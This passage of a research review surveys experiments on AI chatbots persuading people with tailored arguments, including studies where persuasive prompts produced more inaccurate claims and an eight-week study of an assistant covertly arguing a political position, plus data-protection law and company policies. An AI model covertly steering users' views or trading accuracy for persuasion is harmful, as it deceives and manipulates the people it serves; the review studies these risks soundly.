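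The first criticism has some support. After reading, participants said what kind of person would find the message most compelling. Those who read tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read generic ones to answer "somewhat similar" to themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts accept that the tailoring was slight, though statistically detectable. But it can't have been trivial on every issue, since the mismatched messages about NATO did much worse than the tailored ones. And if a model tailors only slightly when told to, campaigners need to know that.

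Hackenburg and Margetts answer the second criticism by saying that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns have such data but seldom have personality tests. They add that they measured attitude change in a large randomised experiment, which several of the studies on the other side did not. Both answers are fair, but they don't show that tailoring with richer information would fail. Hackenburg and Margetts don't claim that it would, and say they expect future experiments to find advantages for tailoring. They conclude only that tailoring isn't guaranteed to help and may need better data and more elaborate methods than many people had assumed.

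Since then, Teeny and Matz have turned to explaining why results differ. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a 2026 review, sets out a framework for classifying studies by design, including the source and type of personal information they use. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, Teeny describes the aim as a message fitted to one person as precisely as an individual seller could make it with all possible information about them, and none of the experiments so far came close to that.

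The dispute also leaves out people's stances and reasons, which belief-based generation needs and which are more closely related to the subject of an argument than either side's data. Someone's openness to experience may suggest a tone for an argument about whaling, and their age may suggest which examples they will recognise, but neither shows whether they care about animal suffering or emissions from cattle farming.

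### Newer experiments

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured donations of real money. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, participants read six short social media posts, each for a different cancer charity, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and human writers wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one suited to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one mismatched post meant for a nearly opposite reader. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a mismatched post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

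In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised the least. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7 per cent of the bonus, generic posts 11.1 per cent and mismatched posts 11.0 per cent. The gain from tailoring was significant in the second experiment (P = 0.010).

GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so the model can't have become better at tailoring. The human writers in the first experiment had academic training in behavioural science and wrote for profiles given to them. Those in the second were ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves, with a $10 prize for each of the ten most successful posts. Writers who belong to an audience may be better at tailoring for it, but the gain was not significantly larger for human posts than for GPT-4.5's. Chance may also have contributed.

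The gain is worth about a quarter of a cent, and the same 10 cents had to cover all six posts, so some of the money for the tailored posts may have come from the other charities rather than from greater generosity. Still, this is one of the few cases in which tailored messages beat generic ones on something other than ratings. In the same experiment, GPT-4.5's tailored posts were rated no higher than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), though both were rated higher than its mismatched ones (4.55). Collecting only ratings would have missed the gain in donations, and comparing tailored posts only with mismatched ones would have shown an advantage on both measures.

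Messages can also be tailored using what people have already written. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) studied automatic replies meant to bring people who post abusive comments back to civil discussion. They took 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit and had Llama 2, an older model with 13 billion parameters, write replies in 36 ways. Some versions used only the comment, while others also used earlier messages in the conversation, ten of the commenter's previous comments, or a summary of the commenter's interests and style.

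Nearly 4,800 people rated replies from seven of these versions. Among raters who saw only the abusive comment and the reply, the version that used the conversation and the commenter's previous comments scored higher than the generic one on likelihood of persuading the commenter. Among raters who also saw the context, only the version that used the conversation alone scored significantly higher than the generic one on this question. Four of the other tailored versions scored worse than the generic one on almost everything except sounding human.

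The details suggest that fine-tuning spoiled the worst replies, rather than too much information about the reader. All four of the worst versions came from models that the researchers had fine-tuned. One of them had the same input as the best version, the conversation and the previous comments, yet 91 per cent of its replies made no attempt to moderate the discussion. It had learned from its training examples to write short retorts. When the original model used the extra information, the effect was harmless or slightly helpful.

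The raters were also judging whether a stranger would be persuaded. Length may have impressed them, since the best version's replies averaged 74 tokens (words or parts of words) and the generic ones 56. Cima and colleagues state that they measured only perceived persuasiveness. They also discuss a field experiment by Bär and colleagues, in which replies that a model had fitted to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posts. That experiment fitted replies to the post and not to its author's beliefs, but it shows that a well-fitted reply can still have the wrong effect.

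### Which experiments come closest to belief-based claims

The climate speeches come closest to fitting an audience's stances. ChatGPT chose a reason for climate action according to a moral value, and the researchers measured how much each reader held that value. Crabtree and colleagues did something similar in conversations about transgender rights. They also measured attitudes and found effects between 0.09 and 0.29 standard deviations. People's stated willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, rose more than their agreement that transgender people should have equal rights and protections. But the climate study measured only ratings and hypothetical donations for the speeches, and neither study compared its value-based arguments with generic ones.

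The two large experiments with GPT-4 compared tailored with generic messages and measured persuasion, but they described people mostly by demographics, and the closest they came to beliefs was party and ideology. In one of them, tailoring hardly changed the argument. The experiments on focal beliefs in *When Information Affects Attitudes* used people's own reasons, but only to dispute them.

None of these experiments gave a model a person's stances on other issues, asked it for a claim that fitted them, and compared that claim's effect on attitudes with a strong generic claim's. In the whaler's case, such an experiment would test whether the comparison with cattle farming persuades environmentalists more than the argument for regulated whaling that works best on people in general.

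| Study | Information used | Comparison | Outcome | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | Generic, mismatched, no message | Attitude change | −1.4 points, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, party, ideology | Generic, control | Attitude change, voting intention | None detected |
| Matz and colleagues, climate speeches | Moral values or ideology | Speeches for other values | Ratings, hypothetical donations | Not measured |
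| Matz and colleagues, Rome and shoes | Most pronounced personality trait | Generic | Ratings, stated spending | Significant for Rome, not for shoes |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness to experience | Less well matched advertisements | Ratings | Not measured |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic, mismatched | Real donations from a 10-cent bonus, ratings | No gain in donations in one experiment, 2.6 per cent of the bonus in the other |
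| Cima and colleagues | Conversation, author's past comments | Generic | Ratings by third parties | Small for the original model, negative after fine-tuning |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Moral values | No conversation | Feelings, attitudes, intentions | Not measured |

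## Tailoring in conversation and over time

The writer of a message has to guess what the reader thinks, but in a conversation the other person can tell them. Suppose the whaler opens by comparing whaling with cattle farming, and the environmentalist replies that she objects to the cruelty, because a harpooned whale can take a long time to die. The whaler can then drop emissions and talk about how the hunters kill. A chatbot can do the same, so even one that starts with no information about a person may soon learn the reasons behind their stances, which debate.org profiles leave out.

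Unlike a generic written message, a chatbot without a profile of the person can still adapt as soon as they reply. An experiment that compares it with a chatbot that has a profile therefore measures only what the profile adds to the conversation. The profile could still help, since people may not volunteer their reasons in a short chat.

### Three ways to personalise a chatbot

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest test, which consisted of three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments had 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom, or 42,357 different people, since some took part in more than one. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then talked to a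 model instructed to persuade them, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, and rated the position again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

Conversations with a model persuaded people more than messages it wrote. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Argyle and colleagues had found no such advantage for conversation in their smaller experiments.

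The researchers tried three methods of personalising the conversations:

- **In the prompt.** The model received the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it.
- **In fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models on about 9,000 earlier conversations that had moved people unusually far. About half of these included the person's rating and reasons, and the researchers also used facts such as age, education, party and how important the issue was to the person.
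- **In the choice of replies.** At each turn, a reward model chose among 12 or 20 draft replies. In the personalised version, it had the person's details when it chose.

Averaged over all methods and experiments, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without it had an effect of 8.5 points, so personalisation increased the effect by about 5 per cent. The sample was large enough to show that the gain is real but small. None of the eleven separate estimates reached 1 point, and two were slightly negative.

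The first method matters most for belief-based generation because it gave the model a person's reasons in their own words. It added 0.62 points in one set of about 25,600 conversations with GPT-4o, but had no detectable effect in two smaller sets with other issues and a wider range of models. ToMAP, the persuader that Han and colleagues trained to track its listener's objections, had gained almost 5 points from such information, but it was persuading another language model.

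Tappin also led the study of video advertisements in which targeting by one characteristic could be 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. That is much larger than 5 per cent, perhaps partly because a video can't respond to its viewer. Some of what targeting achieved there may happen in any conversation, even without a profile. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people differ only a little in which messages persuade them. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, because every chatbot could read the person's replies. The experiments also gave the models people's reasons about the issue under discussion, not their stances on other subjects.

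### Facts against moral values

The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The table compares the others with the plainest, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The last column gives the number of checkable factual claims.

| Instruction to the model | Effect compared with the plain prompt, all experiments | Third experiment only | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
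|---|---|---|---|
| Supply facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Argue like a professional debater | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Be as persuasive as possible (plain prompt) | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
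| Listen first, then argue | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Only the two lowest-ranked instructions told the model to learn about the person before arguing. For moral reframing, the model had to first explore which values shaped the person's worldview, listen for words that suggested fairness, care or loyalty, and then present the position in those terms. A model given this instruction did worse than one given no strategy.

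This counts against instructing a chatbot to use moral reframing, but it doesn't refute the evidence that people can be moved by arguments from their own values. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that human persuaders may carry out such strategies better than chatbots. Asking questions also takes up turns, so a model that uses two of its seven turns to ask them has five left for arguments. A written record of someone's values would save those turns, but the experiments did not test moral reframing with one.

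Across the eight prompts, those that produced more claims tended to persuade better (r = 0.77), and each additional claim went with 0.30 more points of attitude change. At that rate, the whole gain from personalisation equals the gain from about one and a half extra claims. The correlation is uncertain (interval 0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight prompts and they differed in more than the number of claims. In the third experiment, however, the prompt to show that others agree produced nearly as many claims as the debating prompt but persuaded less well than the plain one, so the kind of claim presumably matters too.

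### More claims, fewer of them true

An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of two professionals (r = 0.84), rated 81 per cent of all the claims as more accurate than not. But the most persuasive set-ups produced a smaller share of accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62 per cent of its claims met that standard, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. With the same instructions, GPT-4.5's share fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

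The conversations' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary information prompt but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to produce 25 facts in a short conversation runs out of good ones.

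The reward model produced the same trade-off on a smaller scale. It raised the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.3 points, from a starting level of 7.3, and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, based on their combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation, moved people by 15.9 points. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate.

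### What the 81 per cent compares

A debating experiment with GPT-4 seems to contradict the finding that personalisation adds little. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either GPT-4 or another person, and some of these opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. In the main result, GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 per cent.

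That figure compares personalised GPT-4 with human opponents who had no personal information. It therefore combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of the profile. All the figures below use the same human opponents as their baseline:

| Opponent | Change in the odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
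| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The first two rows show the gain from personalisation. The profile raised the odds by about 49 per cent compared with GPT-4 alone (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49). Salvi and colleagues report that this difference is narrowly significant (P = 0.04). Each condition had 150 debates.

Changes in odds also sound larger than the changes in probability behind them. If half the people who debated a human ended up above some level of agreement, the odds are 1. Multiplying by 1.219 for plain GPT-4 gives a probability of 55 per cent, and multiplying by 1.812 for the personalised version gives 64 per cent. In that example, plain GPT-4 accounts for 5 of the 14 additional percentage points and the profile for 9.

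Even so, 9 points would be a much bigger contribution than the later British experiments found. One possible reason is chance, since a small study that just reaches significance often overstates an effect. The format may also have contributed. The researchers assigned sides at random, so many participants defended a position they didn't hold, and what they wrote was a poor guide to what they believed. A profile could then give GPT-4 information that the debate did not. GPT-4 was also limited to one or two sentences per stage, so it couldn't try a dozen arguments and see which one worked.

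The transcripts fit this second idea. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference between GPT-4's personalised and ordinary texts in features such as tone, readability and analytical language. They suspect that the profile changed which issues GPT-4 raised, which would be the kind of tailoring that belief-based generation aims at, but they leave open whether this happened.

The human debaters were not detectably more persuasive when given the same facts. They had to read the profile and work it into an argument during a timed debate, which may have been too hard. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move further towards the side they had been told to defend. Arguing for a position can strengthen a person's support for it, so some of GPT-4's advantage may have come from preventing this.

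### Outdoing experts without a profile

By 2026, language models were more persuasive than the best human persuaders researchers could recruit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions on British policy issues, and how much further AI moved them.

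| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their persuasive effect rose afterwards, but the increase could be due to chance.

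The researchers report no comparison between AI with and without personal data. In the experiments on opinions, every model was instructed to supply information, which was the best prompt from the 2025 study. So the AI beat the experts without deliberately tailoring its arguments to the listener, beyond using whatever it picked up from the conversation.

The experts' attempts to tailor their arguments didn't help much either. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the partner's values or careful listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This is only a correlation, because the persuaders chose their own strategies, but it agrees with the results for the prompts.

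The AI had a lead because it could write more. It sent an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

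Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. One is that it raises the chance of including an argument the particular listener is receptive to. A chatbot that makes 37 claims may therefore not need to know in advance which argument will appeal to that listener.

A small calculation shows how this could make a profile less useful. As with choosing among several drafts, the chance that at least one of n independent claims suits the listener is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance for each claim. Suppose q is 5 per cent for a generic claim and a profile doubles it to 10 per cent (both figures are invented):

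| Number of claims | Without a profile | With a profile | Profile's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 12 | 46% | 72% | 26 points |
| 37 | 85% | 98% | 13 points |

The profile doubles the chance of success with a single claim but raises it by less than a sixth with 37. Choosing the claim well therefore makes a larger relative difference when it is one sentence than in a long conversation. Still, a single sentence probably won't persuade many people, however well it suits them.

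Claims do not have to be true to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

### How long the effects last

In the first of the 2025 experiments, the researchers contacted participants again after a month. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o was fairly durable for a chat of a few minutes, with 36 per cent of it remaining in one set of conversations and 42 per cent in the other.

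The supplementary tables contain a less expected result about the written messages:

| | Immediately | After a month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o, first set | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, second set | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| Written message by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

A month later, people who had talked with GPT-4o differed from the control group barely more than people who had read a 200-word message written by it. The estimate for the written message is imprecise, with a margin of about 1.5 points either way, but the drop in conversation's advantage over the message was statistically significant (P = 0.019). If the gain from personalisation faded as much as the rest of the conversation's effect, it would fall from 0.43 points to less than 0.2 after a month.

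In the 2026 study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longer, asking participants for their opinions again in September, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4, leaving AI with a lead of 1.5 points.

They also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When participants had a new £1 to divide about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

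### Eight weeks with a chatbot that hides its purpose

Researchers measured all of these effects in people they paid to discuss a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people while they used it for their own purposes.

The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice input and other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used AI could bring a document from their old assistant describing their preferences. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the new assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the person's existing view of a universal basic income when the subject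 came up naturally, at most once in a relevant session. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

The researchers chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance, because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to mention in a conversation about jobs or money. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the treated group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60 per cent by the end. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the treated group's conversations.

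| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point, not significant | 21 percentage points |

The hidden arguments had a barely detectable effect, about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Rarity explains part of this, since 40 per cent of the treated group never met the subject. The researchers corrected for it by dividing the effect by the 51 percentage points by which the treatment had raised the share of people who heard the intended argument:

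0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This estimates the effect on people who heard the argument because of the treatment, and it is still only about a fifth of 0.36. People whose earlier conversations offered more chances to raise the subject heard more of the arguments, but the treatment did not change their views any more than it changed other people's.

The arguments about basic income were short and came as asides in a discussion of something else. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. In a separate survey experiment where they could argue directly, the same two models did much better, moving opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation.

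Timing also enlarges the contrast. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, while many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the hidden arguments' effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure. That comparison isn't randomised, because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group. If the open conversation's effect faded like that of the British ones, to about 40 per cent after a month, it would be about 0.14, or four times that of the hidden arguments instead of ten.

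Compared with the control group, participants were more likely to say that the assistant was biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, but so was the amount of persuasion that caused them. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company could get larger effects by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but that this would make the attempt easier to detect. They add that a determined company might do better than they did, because their instruction was deliberately restrained and they only changed the prompt, without training the models to persuade.

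### Survey experiments and daily life

A survey experiment measures how far a conversation moves people who have it. The effect on a whole population also depends on how many people have one:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

Suppose 5 per cent of a chatbot's users have a persuasive conversation on some issue and it moves them by 8.5 points. The average effect across all users is then 0.425 points. Giving the chatbot everyone's profile would add 0.43 points for those 5 per cent, or about 0.02 points across all users. Raising the share of users who have the conversation from 5 to 6 per cent, without using profiles, would add 0.085 points across all users, about four times as much.

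Such conversations seem to be rare unless someone arranges them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, abortion came up in 0.04 per cent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 per cent. People who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

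People may be easier to influence outside politics. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that people mostly use chatbots for writing, learning and looking things up, often on subjects they know too little about to judge the answers. Most research on personalised persuasion has tested political topics on which participants already had opinions.

Surveys also record only what people say, and the methods that change attitudes can differ from those that change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the prompt to supply information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. How much people felt they had learned predicted their change of attitude (r = 0.85) but not their behaviour. AI's success in raising donations doesn't contradict this, because the prompt there asked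 for a particular kind of information, concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. But the petition result means that the 2025 study's ranking of methods, including the low place of moral reframing, may not hold for actions.

Everyday use should favour tailoring in one respect, because an assistant that someone has used for a year may have far more information about their reasons than any survey profile, and people may like it better for that. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), an earlier study found that users preferred models fine-tuned on their own preferences to models without personalisation. But people can like an assistant without being persuaded by it. In the eight-week experiment, participants who trusted the assistant beforehand moved somewhat further than those who didn't (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.38).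 Since all three groups could bring their preferences from an old assistant, the experiment can't show whether access to those preferences made the hidden arguments any more effective.

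## Misuse, legitimate use and safeguards

The most obvious danger of belief-based generation is that someone could use it to persuade people of positions they would otherwise reject. That danger depends on tailored messages being more persuasive than generic ones, and in most of the experiments the difference was small or undetectable. Other harms come from collecting people's beliefs or sending each group a different message, and these would remain even if tailoring didn't make messages more persuasive.

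### Harms with and without a gain from tailoring

Suppose a company wants to weaken support for a safety law. If a generic message would persuade as many people as a tailored one, the tailoring does no extra harm through persuasion. The message may still do harm through false claims, which the most persuasive chatbots made more often, but a ban on tailoring messages to people's beliefs wouldn't prevent that.

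However, a small average gain could come from a large effect on a few people. Personalisation made chatbot conversations 0.43 points more persuasive on average, which could mean that everyone moved slightly further, or that one person in 50 moved about 20 points further and nobody else was affected by it.

Collecting data on people's beliefs can harm them before anyone writes a message. If a file of their stances on abortion and gay marriage leaks, they may be harassed or lose their jobs. People may also reveal more than they intend, since language models can identify political alignment from conversations about other subjects. Wrong guesses can also do harm, because people can't correct a guess they don't know about.

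Tailoring also makes it easier to tell different groups incompatible things. A whaling company could promise environmentalists a smaller catch and a fishing town more jobs from a larger one. At least one promise is false, even if neither message persuades better than an honest one would. If each group sees only its own message, journalists and opponents may never notice the contradiction. Giving different groups different reasons for the same policy is less troubling if the reasons are true and compatible. Campaigners can check this by asking whether they would publish all the versions side by side.

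The 2021 task makes such contradictions likely, because a program may write claims supporting legal abortion for one person and opposing it for another. The 2022 system at least lets the user keep the same conclusion for every audience.

The last of these harms is that tailored claims can reinforce an audience's existing beliefs, since the easiest way to match those beliefs is to repeat them. Experiments that measure only opinions on the topic would miss this. For example, an appeal to national loyalty might win a conservative's support for a climate policy but also make that person more suspicious of foreigners, which a survey about the policy would not detect.

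### What the inventors intended

In 2021, Alshomary and colleagues identified manipulation as an ethical problem with tailoring arguments to specific people. They considered their own work too basic for the problem to be critical yet, but asked later researchers to pay attention to it. Their assessment was fair, since the claims their programs generated barely reflected the beliefs they were based on. Their stated goal was "to develop systems that bring people together".

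Alshomary and colleagues were more specific a year later, in the 2022 study. They wrote that software that uses people's morals should clearly tell them so, and that any technology meant to convince people should keep them informed about how it uses their information. They said their long-term goal was to give two opposing parties a wider range of arguments, covering the values that matter to each, rather than to use an audience's morals to convince it. In the study, they collected nothing that could link participants' ideologies to their identities.

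This goal doesn't fit well with other parts of the two papers. In 2021 the authors expected software with information about its audience to generate more convincing arguments, and in 2022 they hoped for more effective arguments aimed at specific audiences. They treat such arguments as a way to bridge disagreements, but a disagreement also ends when one side talks the other out of a correct opinion.

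### One system, two uses

A campaigner could ask the 2022 system for an argument against gun control based on loyalty and authority, and show it only to conservatives. A mediator could ask for arguments for and against gun control, based on several sets of values, and show all of them to everyone. One of the mediator's requests might be identical to the campaigner's, so a single request isn't enough to distinguish the two uses.

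The two uses need different data. To send people arguments that match their beliefs, the campaigner has to know or guess what each person believes. The mediator needs only a list of common values, which identifies nobody. Looking for common ground between two particular parties requires information about both, but they can supply it themselves and see how the system uses it.

The system is less suited to the inventors' goal than it first appears. A mediator can use it to look for shared ground by selecting only values that both sides hold. For liberals and conservatives, those would be care and fairness, the framing that both groups preferred. To cover everyone's values in one argument, the mediator would select all five, but the filter would then remove only sentences with no moral content. The result would probably resemble the uncontrolled arguments, which relied heavily on authority.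 For a balanced range, the mediator would have to run the system several times and combine the results.

### European rules on political data and advertising

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations to use data that reveal a person's political opinions. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made the information public. A recorded stance on abortion or the death penalty would probably count as such data, though stances on a public debating profile might be exempt because the person made them public.

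The rules for online political advertising are stricter. The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025, and Article 18 allows advertisers to target people using personal data only under three conditions:

- The organisation responsible must have collected the data from the person concerned.
- The person must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
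- The targeting must not involve profiling based on special categories of data, which, as EUbusiness notes in its summary, include data revealing political opinions.

The first condition rules out copying stances from a debating website or buying them from a data broker. The third condition applies even when the person has consented, so a campaign can't profile Europeans by their stances on the death penalty and send each group a different online advertisement. Guessing the stances is unlikely to get around the rule, because the regulation's preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2024/900* (2024), counts inferred data among the data that reveal political opinions.

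Parties may send newsletters to their members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, but only if they don't use personal data to choose who receives which message. A party that tailored its newsletter to each member's beliefs would have to meet the conditions.

Article 19 requires advertisers who target people with personal data to disclose which groups they targeted, what kinds of data they used and whether an AI system helped target or deliver the advertisement. This requirement doesn't mention AI that only writes the text. Journalists, approved researchers, election observers, civil society organisations and political actors can request the targeting information, which gives them some chance of discovering contradictory promises. National data protection authorities enforce both articles and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum.

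The regulation covers advertising by or for political actors, and advertising designed to influence elections, referendums, voting behaviour or legislation. In its *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025), Google announced it would stop allowing such advertisements on its platforms in the EU. It is less clear whether the rules would apply to a chatbot that raises politics in a private conversation, as the assistant in the eight-week experiment did.

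### What AI companies allow

Leading AI companies differ on whether a campaign may use their models to tailor an honest message. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid using its services to produce individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one first. They also forbid using the services to decide which voter should receive which message, or to run a campaign chatbot for the public. Campaigns may still use them to summarise polls or draft a speech that a person will deliver. The restrictions concern messages produced at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so a single claim about whaling might fall outside them. OpenAI has separate rules on lobbying and on inferring sensitive attributes.

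Anthropic has gradually loosened its rules on political uses of its models. In June 2024, it prohibited using them to promote any candidate, party, issue or position. It narrowed the ban in 2025, after users complained that it also blocked policy research and political writing. Anthropic said the new version prohibited deceptive or disruptive uses and targeting voters. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the latest policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and no longer contains a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

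Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still forbids fake accounts, concealed sponsorship, false political information and mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin from voters. It also forbids manipulative techniques that impair people's decision-making. But it has no specific rule against fitting a truthful, openly sponsored message to a voter's beliefs.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified in December 2024, forbids deliberately misleading claims about democratic processes and using personal data without legally required consent. It doesn't mention tailored political persuasion.

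The evidence on persuasion gives some support to rules that focus on deception. If tailoring adds little persuasive effect, false claims and hidden sponsors are the more serious problem. But unlike a ban on deception, a ban on tailoring gives campaigns less reason to collect data on people's beliefs.

Company rules are also a limited safeguard. In April 2025, critics objected when OpenAI gave deception a lower priority in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, and added that the risk is hard to evaluate before a model's release. But these terms bind only the company's customers, so a campaign can avoid them by running an open model on its own computers.

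The companies' tests also focus on deception. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two models responded appropriately in 90 and 94 per cent of simulated attempts to get help with influence operations involving fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Anthropic also tested whether models could run such an operation on their own. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Two models completed more than half the tasks without safeguards, though they would still have needed substantial human direction.

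### Known cases

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, which deceived people about who was speaking. The report does not establish that any of these operations fitted their text to readers' recorded beliefs, so it doesn't document a case of belief-based targeting in 2025 or 2026. The lack of a documented case here is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because the report covers only one company's models and outsiders may never see a message sent privately to one person.

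Usage figures don't settle the question either. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002 per cent contained requests that broke its election rules. If that share refers to the whole sample, it is about five conversations. But the analysis covered Anthropic's consumer app, and a campaign that wanted thousands of messages would more likely connect its own software to the model.

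### Warning people about persuasion

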